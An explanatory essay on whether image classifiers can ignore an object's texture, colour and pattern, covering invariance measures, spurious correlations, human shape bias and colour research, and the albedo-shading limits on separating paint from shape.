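# Can an image classifier ignore an object's texture, colour and pattern?

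## What would it mean for a classification to ignore an object's surface?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for its contents, such as "van" or "tabby cat". Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a white van. A painter then covers the van in black and white checks, and the photographer takes a second picture from the same spot, in the same light and with the same background. Most people would call the object a van both times, because paint does not affect whether something is a van. If a classifier labels the first picture "van" and the second "crossword puzzle", the paint must be the cause, because nothing else changed.

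An object's *surface* is its texture, colour and pattern. A *repainting* is any change of surface that leaves the object's shape and pose, the lighting and the background unchanged. Requiring a neural network to keep its label fixed under repainting can mean several things, some much harder to meet than others.

### From pixels to a label

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers. The classifier is a function, usually written f, from such lists to labels. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer uses adjustable weights to combine the numbers from the previous layer. Researchers call the resulting intermediate numbers *features*. A training program runs labelled pictures through the network and gradually adjusts the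 weights so that the correct label scores higher, which means the features are learned rather than chosen by hand. The last layer produces one score per label. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the label with the largest number is the answer.

Most image classifiers are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides a small window of weights, called a filter, across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. One filter might respond to vertical edges wherever they appear. Each filter covers only a few pixels, so the network combines evidence about the outline of a whole van over many layers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches (196 if each patch is 16 pixels wide and the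 picture is 224). It turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a marker for the patch's position. Its self-attention layers then combine information from all the patches at once, so the front and rear of the van can affect each other's features from the first layer on.

A convolutional network has nearness and two-dimensional layout built into every layer, while a transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that transformers therefore need more training data. When trained on ImageNet alone, their transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, and they matched or beat those networks only after training on 14 million to 300 million pictures.

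ImageNet, the collection behind much of this research, held 14,197,122 labelled pictures in 21,841 categories by August 2014 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Most experiments use the subset from its annual competition, which has about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes, with one correct label per picture.

### Texture, colour, pattern and shape

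*Texture* is fine, repeating local variation across a surface, such as wood grain or fur. *Pattern* is a larger arrangement of colours or marks, such as stripes or lettering. *Colour* requires no arrangement. For example, a smooth white door has a colour but hardly any texture. *Global shape* is an object's overall outline and the arrangement of its parts, while *local shape* is the edges and contours within a small region, such as the curve of a wheel arch.

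Researchers define "texture" and "pattern" differently. *Reframing Pattern* (He, Dykes and colleagues, 2025) reviews how several disciplines use the words and recommends "texture" for the look of a material and "pattern" for structured repetition. It acknowledges an overlap, since a texture becomes pattern-like once its repeated elements are easy to pick out. *Describing Textures in the Wild* (Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues, 2013) uses "texture" for both. It sorts 5,640 pictures under 47 texture terms, including "striped" and "chequered", so the van's checks would be a texture in its scheme. It leaves out "corrugated" because that word has more to do with the shape of a surface.

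Texture, colour and pattern are also hard to separate when people label real photographs. For *ImageNet-X* (2022), Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues asked annotators to compare each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures with three typical pictures of its class and mark what differed. The definitions gave a sheared sheep as an example of different texture and a striped object as an example of different pattern. Annotators marked pattern for 15,401 pictures and texture for only 878. They tended to mark pattern and colour together, which is unsurprising because stripes need at least two shades. The sheep example also mixes texture with shape, because shearing changes the animal's outline as well as its wool.

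Mathematics does not sharply separate texture from pattern or outline either. *The pointwise multiscale texture operator* (Fernández García and Fernández Muñiz, 2026) notes that texture has no universally accepted definition. A definition would have to settle what counts as the repeating element, how to measure repetition, and over which range of scales. The paper proposes blurring an image by increasing amounts and recording how fast the value at each point changes. For stripes whose brightness follows the wave cos(ωx), a blur of width σ multiplies the contrast by exp(−ω²σ²/2), and the rate of change peaks at σ = 1/ω, roughly a sixth of the distance from one stripe to the next. Stripes a centimetre apart produce a peak at a blur of about 1.6 millimetres, and stripes a metre apart at about 16 centimetres. The same formula holds at every scale, so it does not give a width at which texture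 becomes pattern. The measure also responds to a single sharp edge, which could be the outline of the object.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, a definition often used in work on classifiers. Many shapes together can therefore count as a texture, as in an image filled with bottles, though a single bottle does not. The paper's definition of object shape includes all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette.

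Every painted square on the checked van has four straight edges, and within a window a few pixels wide, one of those edges can look just like the edge of a door panel. A network that relies on local shape may therefore still react to the paint.

### Invariance to a stated set of changes

If x is a picture and T is a change to it, T(x) is the picture after the change. A classifier f is *invariant* to T if f(T(x)) = f(x) for every picture x. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, extend the definition to a set of changes, so that f is invariant to the set if every change in it leads to the same output.

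A claim that a classifier is invariant has no definite content unless it specifies the set of changes. Every classifier is invariant to the change that does nothing. A classifier invariant to all changes would have to give vans and cars the same label, since one possible change replaces a picture of a van with a picture of a car. Useful sets lie between these extremes, such as all the single colours in a car maker's catalogue, or everything a sign-writer could put on a van. Success on the catalogue colours is weak evidence that a classifier would also ignore a sign-writer's designs.

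Much of the theory deals with shifts and rotations, which a computer can apply directly to the pixels and approximately undo, but the definition also covers other changes. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) lists snow, lighting and season among the changes that a designer may require a classifier to withstand. A change of paint is similar because it alters the scene in front of the camera, so T(x) is the picture the camera would have taken if the van had been a different colour. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives a statistical theory of such "what if" comparisons.

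A related property, *equivariance*, requires the output or an internal representation to change with the input in a known, matching way. In symbols, f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)), where T′ is the matching change. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (2023) gives the example of a program that draws a box around an object. If the object moves five pixels to the right, the box should too. Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing. A convolutional filter responds to an edge wherever the edge lies, so its response moves with the edge, but the network's label can still depend on position. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) explains that even pooling, which condenses neighbouring values into one, does not guarantee an invariant label.

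*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proves that a network's final output must be invariant if its features are, but that the output can be invariant even when the features are not. So a network can give a van the same label whatever its paint and still carry, somewhere in its layers, the information needed to tell that the van is checked.

### Which demand?

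Someone who wants a classifier to ignore paint has to decide whether the label or the scores should stay the same. Suppose repainting a van lowers its "van" score from 0.99 to 0.55 and raises its "car" score to 0.45. The label stays "van" despite the large change in scores. But if the "van" score falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and the "car" score rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the label changes even though the scores barely do. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) criticises measures that use only the distance between scores, because they can rate such a change of label as high invariance. It proposes a measure that is high only if the model picks the same class for both pictures with high confidence.

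Then there is the choice between every repainting and most of them. Let S be the set of repaintings and y the correct label.

- *Average accuracy* is the share of all combinations of an object x and a repainting T in S for which f(T(x)) = y.
- *Worst-case accuracy* is the share of objects x for which f(T(x)) = y holds for every T in S.

If each object appears in every paint, worst-case accuracy cannot exceed average accuracy. As S grows, worst-case accuracy can only fall or stay level, while the average may rise or fall. The average is probably the better measure for sorting a photo archive, but it is a poor guide where one misread vehicle could cause an accident.

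S might contain the paint jobs found on an ordinary road, or everything a printer can produce, including a design computed to fool this particular network. Quiroga and colleagues note that if we treat the changes as attacks, measuring invariance is equivalent to measuring the strength of an attack. In *Manitest*, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) used a similar idea to score invariance to shifts, rotations and changes of size. They search for the smallest change that flips the label of each picture, then average over pictures. Two classifiers with similar accuracy had different scores. A version for paint would first need a measure of how different two paint jobs are, which is harder to define than the size of an angle.

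Finally, the requirement to ignore surface may apply to every class or only to some. A repainted van is still a van, but surface defines some other classes, and a classifier that ignored surface in those classes would be wrong. A sensible specification therefore lists both the classes and the surface changes it covers.

### Why accuracy has to come in

A classifier that labels every picture "van", with the same scores each time, meets even the strictest version of these demands. Its output stays the same when the object's paint changes, but also when anything else in the picture does.

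Kvinge and colleagues rotated images in steps of 45 degrees and measured how much networks' final scores changed. They compared networks trained on handwritten digits with networks whose weights were still random. The untrained networks' scores were far more invariant than those of the trained networks, including trained networks with rotation built into their design. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that untrained networks are insensitive to any input. A measure of invariance therefore means little without the network's accuracy.

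A small invented example makes the difference concrete. A model receives ten pictures, showing one van and one car in five paints each.

| Repainting | Answer for the van | Answer for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Red | van | car |
| Black and white checks | car | car |
| Wood grain | van | van |
| Zebra stripes | van | car |
| Lettering | van | car |

Eight of the ten answers are correct, so average accuracy is 80 per cent. Consistency is the share of pairs of answers for the same vehicle that agree. *ML4ML* (2021) defines full invariance as agreement in every such pair. The van's five pictures make ten pairs, of which six agree, and the same is true of the car's, so consistency is 60 per cent. Worst-case accuracy counts a vehicle as correct only if the model classifies it correctly in all five paints. It is zero here, because the model gets the van wrong in checks and the car wrong in wood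 grain. Using the single most damaging paint for both vehicles would instead give 50 per cent, so it is worth checking which measure a published "worst case" refers to.

The classifier that always outputs "van" would score 50 per cent on both average and worst-case accuracy, and 100 per cent on consistency. It scores higher than the model on two of the three measures, though it cannot distinguish a van from a car. Its accuracy is 50 per cent because there are only two classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, both accuracy figures would drop to 0.1 per cent, but its consistency would still be 100 per cent.

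## When is texture, colour or pattern part of the concept?

A classifier should ignore a repainting only if the repainting leaves the correct label unchanged. The correct label of picture x, written c(x), is the label given by the *intended concept*, which is the rule for applying labels that the designer or user wants the classifier to follow. A repainting T is *permitted* for x if c(T(x)) = c(x). A classifier that is right about x and invariant to T gives T(x) the same label as x, which is correct exactly when T is permitted.

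For vans this condition is almost too obvious to state, but other classes are less straightforward.

### Cats, honeycombs, apples and zebras

A chair painted green or covered in tartan is still a chair. Cats are different, because ImageNet has separate classes for tabbies and tiger cats, and both names describe a coat. If a tabby's coat turned plain black, neither name would fit. A classifier that ignored coats could do little better than guess between the two classes.

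A honeycomb painted blue is still a honeycomb, so a classifier can ignore its colour. But a piece of honeycomb can have any outline, and people recognise it by its repeating hexagonal cells. These cells are both its texture and its local shape, and a classifier that ignored them would have almost no other features to use. Colour and texture can also provide much of the information in medical and satellite images.

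In other classes, an object's surface is evidence for the label but not part of its meaning. A Granny Smith is a variety of apple, so one painted red is still a Granny Smith to a botanist, though nobody could tell from a photograph. Likewise, a horse painted with stripes is still a horse if the label records what the thing is, but convincing stripes change the label if it records what a careful viewer would say about the picture. An unmarked police car is a police car on the first reading and an ordinary car on the second. People assigned ImageNet's labels by looking at photographs, which favours the second reading for classifiers trained on those labels.

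The wrong invariance can make two classes indistinguishable. Suppose a transformation T removes the stripes from a picture of a zebra, and the result could just as well be a picture of a horse. A classifier that is invariant to T cannot tell that zebra from that horse. Real zebras also differ from horses in their ears, mane and tail, so some evidence would remain. But if two apple varieties have the same shape, removing their texture, colour and pattern would leave nothing to tell them apart.

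Surface appearance can matter even for vans, because ImageNet's competition classes include "police van" as well as "minivan" and "moving van". Most paint jobs don't change a minivan's class, but police markings might. Anyone who edits a trained classifier to ignore a texture, colour or pattern therefore has to exclude from the edit the classes where it matters.

A coarser set of labels can remove the conflict. Let g replace each label with a broader one, so that "zebra" and "horse" both become "equine". If c(T(x)) = c(x), then g(c(T(x))) = g(c(x)), so every repainting that was permitted before is still permitted, and some others become permitted too. For example, removing a zebra's stripes may change "zebra" to "horse", but "equine" stays correct. Similarly, "cat" covers tabbies, tiger cats and plain black cats. ImageNet would benefit from a coarser label for horses, since its only competition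 class for them is "sorrel", the name of a reddish-brown coat, and strictly speaking this leaves a grey horse with no correct label.

Coarser labels carry less information. "Equine" doesn't help someone count the zebras in a mixed herd, and the coarsest label, "object", stays correct however an object is repainted but doesn't distinguish one kind of object from another.

### Four reasons to call a correlation spurious

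Researchers often call a cue *spurious* if a classifier should not use it. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the correlation comes from coincidence or a shared cause. Bell and Wang (2026) surveyed the literature in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found that machine-learning researchers rarely use the word this way.

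They searched the database Semantic Scholar for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers that had at least one citation and a free PDF. They removed irrelevant papers and low-quality preprints from a random sample of 200, which left 49, and added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies. Both researchers coded these 65 papers independently, then compared their readings and agreed on a codebook. They and an assistant applied it to the remaining 513 papers and kept 222, for a total of 287.

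Only 12 of the 287 papers used a causal definition. Far more relied on what Bell and Wang call *pragmatic frames*, judgements about what a correlation does in practice. A paper could count under several frames.

| Frame | A model should use only correlations that | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | hold on new data | 126 |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 |
| Harmfulness | cause no social or ethical harm | 80 |
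| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 |

The search terms pick out researchers who already regard some correlations as faults, so we can't use the counts to estimate how common that view is in the field. The counts show that researchers who hold it have no single test for deciding which correlations are faults.

Whether a feature is relevant depends on the task and the available labels. Red paint is irrelevant if a fire engine is defined as a vehicle equipped to fight fires, with ladders and hoses, but it may be relevant to a system that spots emergency vehicles in traffic, because fire services choose the colour to be noticed. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of a person holding a tench, a freshwater fish. Only the fish is relevant to the label, because ImageNet has a class for tench but none for anglers. Bell and Wang also quote a 2024 paper by Ye and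 colleagues that counts "background, texture, and secondary objects" as non-essential features. Treating texture as non-essential may be reasonable for fire engines, but it would be a mistake for tabby cats, which are defined by their coat pattern.

Under the generalizability frame, red is a good cue for fire engines in a country that paints them all red, but not at the many airports where they are yellow-green. Bell and Wang mainly complain that researchers rarely specify which new data a correlation should hold on. No correlation holds on all possible data, so without that detail every correlation would be spurious. They mention a more precise proposal by Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), that correlations should hold under "valid interventions", meaning changes that don't affect the outcome. Permitted repaintings are one example, but someone still has to decide which interventions are valid.

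Whether a classifier's reliance on colour is harmful depends on the consequences of each mistake. A driverless car that fails to recognise a yellow-green fire engine might block its way, while one that mistakes a red lorry for a fire engine probably loses a few seconds by pulling over. The classifier could therefore treat red paint as evidence for "fire engine", as long as it never treated other colours as evidence against it. A designer who cared only about accuracy on new pictures would have no reason to treat the two errors differently.

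The human-likeness frame requires knowing how people use shape and surface. Psychologists have studied this with both children and adults.

### How children extend a new word

In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two- and three-year-olds and adults an unfamiliar U-shaped wooden object, about two inches wide, and called it a "dax". *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)* (Van der Zee, Zulch and Mills, 2012) describes the experiment. The other objects differed from the dax in size, shape or texture, with cloth or sponge in place of bare wood. According to Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You’re A Dog*, the experimenters sometimes held up one object and asked whether it was a dax, and sometimes held up two and asked which one was. Children and adults tended to extend the word to objects of the same shape, even when the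 size or texture differed. The word and the object were both new, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge of them.

Psychologists call this tendency the shape bias. In research on neural networks, the same term refers to a score on a particular test. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues review thirty years of follow-up work in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*. Smith is a co-author, so the review is partly a defence of their own field, but they concede that the original study's sample was too small and its statistics too weak by today's standards. They still consider the effect robust because later studies tied it to learning outside the laboratory. For example, when experimenters taught young children to attend to shape earlier than usual, the children then learned nouns faster.

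Children seem to weight surface according to the kind of thing they think they are naming. English-speaking three-year-olds extended a name by shape alone if the object looked lifeless, but if it had eyes or shoes, they extended the name only to objects that matched it in several ways, including shape and texture. Japanese-speaking children already did this at two, when English-speaking children still went by shape. When an experimenter called a non-solid substance "some dax", English-speaking children attended to its material. A classifier with both vans and tabbies on its list has to weight surface in roughly the same way.

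How and where children are tested also affects whether they go by shape or material. With deformable objects, children who had to choose between two objects went by shape, while those asked a yes-or-no question accepted a match in either shape or material. Sixteen-month-olds in a highchair, where they usually eat, relied more on material than those sitting at a table.

Psychologists disagree about what causes the shape bias. Kucker and colleagues think children learn it from regularities in the words they hear, since most early English nouns name solid things that are alike in shape. *How specific is the shape bias* reports that three-year-olds also went by shape when asked for an object of the same kind, with no new name given. It concludes that the bias comes from children's beliefs about kinds of object, not from associative learning. If Kucker and colleagues are right, the human standard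 depends partly on a person's language and vocabulary. Bell and Wang raise a similar objection to using human-likeness as the standard, because some findings about visual perception differ substantially between societies.

### When colour helps adults

For adults, how useful colour is depends on the object. In *Color diagnosticity in object recognition*, Tanaka and Presnell (1999) gave 30 students 48 object names and ten seconds per name to write down three perceptual features. The students then named each object's typical colour. An object was high in *colour diagnosticity* if it was among the 12 for which students most often listed a colour first and at least 80 per cent agreed on its typical colour. Bananas, stop signs and fire engines qualified, but chairs did not. Although 90 per cent of the students said that chairs are typically brown, nobody listed brown first. Tables are brown too,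 so the colour does little to distinguish a chair from other furniture.

In a later experiment, 30 other students read a word, saw a picture and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. For objects with a diagnostic colour, they took 612 milliseconds on average when the picture was in the usual colour, 667 when it was grey and 718 when it was in a wrong colour, such as blue for a banana. For the other objects, the times were 630, 635 and 662 milliseconds, but these differences were not statistically reliable.

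Tanaka and Presnell had 36 students name pictures without showing them a word first, because a student who has just read "banana" may simply look for yellow. Colour still sped up naming for objects with a diagnostic colour. In another test they blurred the pictures, which slowed recognition of both groups of objects, but more for those without a diagnostic colour. The evidence for that difference is weaker, because it was not significant when they analysed it object by object.

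Tanaka and Presnell's results are less consistent for individual objects. Only carrots, corn and lemons were recognised faster in colour in every task. Eight of the 12 diagnostic objects were natural, so being a fruit or vegetable may explain part of the effect. In 1988 Biederman and Ju found no benefit from colour in five experiments, even for objects whose colour their judges considered diagnostic. Tanaka and Presnell attributed this to the choice of objects, since their own students rated the colour of several as only moderately or weakly diagnostic.

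A later meta-analysis, *The role of color in object recognition*, supports the main finding. It pooled 35 experiments with 1,535 participants and found an average benefit from colour of 0.28 standard deviations. The benefit was 0.43 for objects with a diagnostic colour and a marginal 0.18 for the rest. It also found that colour helps people recognise manufactured objects as well as natural ones, whereas Tanaka and Presnell had thought it helped mainly with natural ones.

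In Tanaka and Presnell's first experiment, all 30 students gave red as the typical colour of a fire engine, and 97 per cent listed it first. In the matching test, students took 556 milliseconds to confirm a red fire engine, 693 for a grey one and 775 for one in a wrong colour. Yet they were no faster at naming a fire engine in red (786 milliseconds) than in grey (771). Wrong colours seldom caused errors. Across all objects in the matching test, the error rate was 5 per cent in wrong colours and 2 per cent in the usual ones.

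A classifier modelled on these students might give a blue fire engine a lower score but would still label it a fire engine. The human-likeness frame therefore supports using colour as evidence without letting it determine the label. A designer who defines fire engines by their equipment would exclude colour altogether.

### Textures that a network ties to objects

Classifiers trained on ImageNet have learned some links between texture and label that a designer would want and others that look accidental. In *Explorations in Texture Learning*, Hoak and McDaniel (2024) ran Cimpoi and colleagues' texture pictures through ResNet50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and recorded how often pictures of each texture received each ImageNet label. ResNet50 dates from 2015, so the results describe an older generation of networks.

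The network labelled 73.1 per cent of the honeycombed pictures "honeycomb" and 65.5 per cent of the cobwebbed ones "spider web". It labelled 38.1 per cent of the striped pictures "zebra" and 16.9 per cent "tiger". Hoak and McDaniel expected links like these, but they did not expect "bib" to be the most common label for polka-dotted pictures, at 24.7 per cent. They easily found several dotted bibs among ImageNet's training pictures. They had also expected the network to label scaly pictures as fish or reptiles, but the most common label was "honeycomb", at 13.5 per cent. The top three labels for chequered pictures were "wool", "tray" and "crossword puzzle", each at around 10 per cent.

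The honeycomb figure is hard to interpret because the honeycombed pictures include real honeycombs, for which the label is correct, as well as bathroom tiles, for which it is wrong. Most of the other pictures show a surface with no clear object, but the network still had to assign one of its labels. The percentages therefore show which labels the network assigns to textures when little else is in view. A striped van also has a van's outline, which the network might use to classify it.

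The label-preservation condition helps sort these links. Stripes are good evidence for a zebra, and a classifier separating zebras from horses should probably use them. Dots have nothing to do with whether something is a bib, since a plain bib is still a bib. But the training data doesn't distinguish the two kinds of link, because in both cases a pattern and a label often occur together.

### Why the labels cannot settle it

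Suppose every fire engine in a training set is red and has the shape of a fire engine, and every other vehicle is a white van. At least four simple rules fit all the labels. Each row of the table shows when a rule gives the answer "fire engine".

| Rule | Fire-engine shape, red | Fire-engine shape, yellow | Van shape, red | Van shape, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | yes | yes | no | no |
| Colour | yes | no | yes | no |
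| Shape and colour | yes | no | no | no |
| Shape or colour | yes | yes | yes | no |

The training set contains only the combinations in the first and last columns, where the rules agree. All four rules score 100 per cent on it and on any test set gathered in the same way. A million more pictures of red fire engines would not distinguish between them. If k yes-or-no features always occur together, 2^k − 2 combinations never appear, and 2^(2^k − 2) rules fit the data. Adding lettering on the side as a third feature raises the number of rules from 4 to 64. More generally, Bell and Wang say that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set, and that developers have limited control over which one training finds.

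Real data are usually less extreme. A training set might include a few yellow fire engines, or a few cows on sand among the many on grass. The labels then contain some information about the intended concept, but a classifier can ignore it and lose little accuracy. If 1 per cent of the pictures break the link between colour and label, a rule based on colour alone is still correct on the other 99 per cent.

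Different learners generalise differently from ambiguous examples. Van der Zee and colleagues repeated part of the dax experiment with Gable, a border collie who knew the names of 43 toys. After Gable had spent ten minutes with a furry, U-shaped dax, they asked him to fetch "dax" from pairs of objects. In all ten trials that paired an object of the dax's size with a larger one, he brought the one that matched in size. He showed no preference for the same shape. A second test, with a new word and new objects, suggested that he was not just choosing the smallest toy. After 39 days with the dax, he tended to choose by texture. The study tested only one dog, and the researchers had to change the materials and procedure for him. Still, a single named object is compatible with rules based on shape, size or texture, and Gable did not adopt the shape rule that children use.

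A designer has to supply more than labels on the usual pictures to rule out the unwanted rules. One option is to add counterexamples. In the fire-engine table, a yellow fire engine labelled "fire engine" rules out "colour" and "shape and colour". A red van labelled "van" then rules out "shape or colour", which leaves shape. For zebras, a plain horse labelled "horse" and a striped sofa labelled "sofa" leave only the rule that requires both the shape and the stripes. A network with a built-in general preference for shape would therefore work for fire engines but not for zebras. Counterexamples are hard to find because there are few photographs of polka-dotted fire engines and many other combinations to cover.

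A designer could instead write the rule down, for example "a fire engine is a vehicle equipped to fight fires, whatever its colour". The people labelling the pictures then know what to do with a yellow one. The rule can also guide a model that takes text along with pictures, but an ordinary image classifier doesn't take text, so someone has to turn the rule into labels or a constraint on training. Written rules also leave gaps. This one does not cover a retired fire engine converted into a camper van.

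The third option is a list of permitted repaintings for each class. For fire engines, the list might contain every paint job. For tabbies, it might allow a change from grey to brown fur but none that removes the markings, and for Granny Smiths, only small shifts in the shade of green. A designer can turn such a list directly into a test of invariance. However, a classifier that labels every cat a tabby would pass, like the one that always outputs "van". The designer therefore also needs a list of repaintings that should change the label, such as turning the tabby's coat plain black.

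## Can one image separate an object's paint from its shape?

We could require a classifier to give a van the same label however it is painted. To meet this requirement fully, the classifier could use only the parts of a picture that paint cannot alter. How much information those parts contain depends on how light, shape and paint combine to make a picture.

### How a matte surface gets its brightness

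A matte surface, such as chalk or a wall in flat emulsion, scatters light evenly and looks equally bright from every direction. *Albedo* is the fraction of light that a point on a surface reflects, from 0 for perfect black to 1 for perfect white. *Shading* is the brightness the point would have if its albedo were 1. The brightness I that a camera records at a pixel is the product of the two:

I = albedo × shading

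Shading depends on the light and on the object's shape. For a single distant lamp, it equals the lamp's strength times the cosine of the angle between the lamp's direction and the direction the surface faces. If the strength is 1, a van panel that faces the lamp has a shading of 1, and a panel turned 60 degrees away has 0.5. Paint changes the albedo but not the shading. In a colour picture, the same equation holds separately for red, green and blue.

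The camera records only the product of albedo and shading. A white panel with an albedo of 0.8 and a shading of 0.3 has a brightness of 0.24, and so does a grey panel with an albedo of 0.3 and a shading of 0.8. Adelson and Pentland (1996), in *The perception of shading and reflectance*, point out that nothing can undo this multiplication, so any method of separating the two factors has to assume something about the world. Mélou, Quéau and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Reflectance Estimation from Multi-view Images*, list the unknowns in the same equation. Each pixel supplies one equation with six unknowns, one for the albedo, two for the direction of the surface and three for the light, so three remain even when the light is known exactly.

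### The workshop

Adelson and Pentland illustrate the problem with a workshop that builds stage sets. A customer brings in a picture of nine grey parallelograms, which people see as a striped sheet of metal folded into a zigzag, and asks for a scene that will look just like the picture. A painter, a lighting designer and a sheet-metal worker can each build such a scene almost alone, and a supervisor can combine their skills.

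| Who plans the scene | What they build | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Painter | A flat sheet with nine painted patches | $193 |
| Lighting designer | A flat white sheet lit by nine specially shaped spotlights | $278 |
| Sheet-metal worker | An unpainted sheet, cut and bent at odd angles | $155 |
| Supervisor | A sheet with painted stripes and two right-angled folds | $47 |

The supervisor's bill leaves out the floodlight and charges for only one of three painted rectangles. At the listed prices, the total should be $62, which is still the lowest. Adelson and Pentland admit they chose the prices to get this result. The prices represent assumptions about which scenes are likely, and people see the cheapest scene.

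The metal worker's scene looks right from only one position, but the painter's method works for any picture, since a skilled enough painter can copy anything onto a flat sheet. A vision system therefore has to favour other explanations over paint without ruling paint out. Adelson and Pentland wrote a program that first looks for a simple shape, then places the light so that shading explains as much as possible, and attributes the rest to paint. It found the zigzag, but a version with every fold pointing the other way met its criteria equally well. People also see this picture flip in depth if they look at it for a while.

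### What total invariance to paint would cost

The matte equation limits any classifier that ignores all paint. Suppose two matte objects, A and B, have the same outline and are seen from the same position against the same background, with shadings sA and sB. Let J be any picture that has the same background and, at every point inside the outline, is no brighter than either shading.

1. Paint A so that its albedo at each point is J/sA. Its picture is then (J/sA) × sA = J. The paint is physically possible because J is at most sA, so the albedo is at most 1. (Where the shading is zero, J is zero too, and any paint will do.)
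2. Paint B with albedo J/sB. Its picture is also J.
3. A classifier that is invariant to every repainting of A must give A's original picture the same label as J.
4. If it is also invariant to every repainting of B, it must give B's original picture the same label as J.
5. So it must give A and B the same label, whatever paint they started with.

Suppose A has a shading of 0.8 at one pixel and B has a shading of 0.5 there. To produce J = 0.4 at that pixel, A needs an albedo of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and B needs 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. B could not produce a brightness of 0.6, because it would need an albedo of 1.2, which would mean reflecting more light than it received.

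A ball and a flat disc of the same radius R, both lit from the direction of the camera, can look identical. The disc's shading is 1 everywhere. The ball's is √(1 − r²/R²) at a distance r from the centre, which falls from 1 in the middle to 0.87 halfway out and to 0 at the rim. A disc painted so that its albedo equals the ball's shading at every point looks the same as a white ball. To ignore all paint, a classifier with the labels "ball" and "plate" would therefore have to give both objects the same label, unless something outside the outline, such as a dining table, distinguished them.

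A classifier that ignores paint entirely can therefore use only the object's outline and the context. It can rely on the outline only if the repaintings it must ignore exclude camouflage. Where the background is no brighter than the object's shading, a painter can make the object disappear by copying the background onto it. A classifier invariant to that repainting would have to give a van the same label as the empty street behind it.

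All of this follows from the matte model, which makes several assumptions:

- The surfaces are matte and opaque, and they do not glow.
- The painter can give every point any albedo from 0 to 1.
- Light does not bounce from one part of an object to another. In reality, repainting a van's door slightly changes the light that reaches its wing mirror.
- The background is the same for both objects, including any shadows they cast on the ground.
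- There is only one picture, and the camera records brightness in proportion to the light it receives.

Relaxing some of these assumptions changes little. If real paints have albedos between 0.05 and 0.9, the ball and the disc can still look the same wherever their shadings differ by a factor of at most 18, which is everywhere except the outermost 0.15 per cent of the ball's radius. In most photographs that ring is narrower than a pixel. Bounced light matters less when the paint is darker, because dark surfaces reflect little of it.

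*In Search of Illumination Invariants* (Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, 2000) proves a related and more severe result about light. For matte objects lit by distant lamps, no measurement of a picture can stay the same under every change of lighting and still differ between objects. Given almost any two pictures I and J, the proof constructs one smooth object that produces I under one lamp and J under another. Each picture gives an equation relating albedo and shape. Combining the two equations removes the albedo and leaves an equation for shape alone, which always has a solution. The albedo then follows from the shape. A measurement that ignored lighting completely would therefore have to give the same value for every picture.

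Chen and colleagues looked for a measurement that light rarely changes, rather than one that light never changes. They found one in the direction in which brightness rises most steeply at each point, and checked it on more than 20 million measurements from 1,280 pictures of 20 objects. A designer who wants a classifier to ignore paint could likewise look for a measurement that paint rarely changes.

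### Ways around the limit

The argument about A and B depends on unusual paint. To make a disc look like a ball, the painter has to vary the albedo smoothly across the whole surface so that it exactly matches the ball's shading. But vans on the road are usually one colour, or a few colours with sharp boundaries.

A single colour does not hide any shading unless it is perfect black. If a van's albedo is a everywhere, the brightness at points p and q is a × s(p) and a × s(q), so their ratio is s(p)/s(q), which does not depend on a. A classifier that used only such ratios would ignore the van's colour and still detect the edge where the roof meets the side. On a checked van, this works only for points within the same square, because the ratio between points in adjacent squares also depends on the paint.

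Barron and Malik (2020), in *Shape, Illumination, and Reflectance from Shading*, build a method on such regularities. Infinitely many combinations of shape, paint and light can reproduce any one picture exactly, so their program searches for the most likely one. It favours paint that is constant over large areas, uses few colours, and has common colours such as white, green and brown rather than neon pink. It also favours smooth shapes and natural light. On a standard set of test objects, it recovered shape, paint and light better than all earlier methods. But someone must first mark the object's outline, and the program can still get the answer wrong when the paint is unlikely. Kingdom (2008), in *Perceiving light versus material*, notes that people rarely confuse the effects of light with those of material, so everyday scenes must usually contain enough clues to tell them apart.

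Highlights also help separate shape from paint. Varnish and clear lacquer reflect some light like a mirror before it reaches the pigment. This light is added to the brightness rather than multiplied by the albedo, so darker pigment cannot remove it. A glossy black van still has bright lines along the curves of its bodywork. A matt finish would remove those lines, so highlights get around the limit only if the permitted repaintings leave the gloss unchanged.

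The other ways need more than one ordinary photograph:

- *Several views.* A point on a matte surface looks equally bright from every side, so a program can match points between pictures and calculate their positions. A cardboard van painted to look solid gives itself away as soon as the camera moves. A video from a moving camera supplies the same evidence.
- *Several lights.* Mélou and colleagues explain that three pictures from one position, under three known lights that do not lie in one plane, are enough to find both the albedo and the direction of a matte surface. Each picture gives one equation, which makes three equations for three unknowns.
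- *A depth sensor.* Some cameras record the distance to each point along with its colour, which supplies the shape directly.

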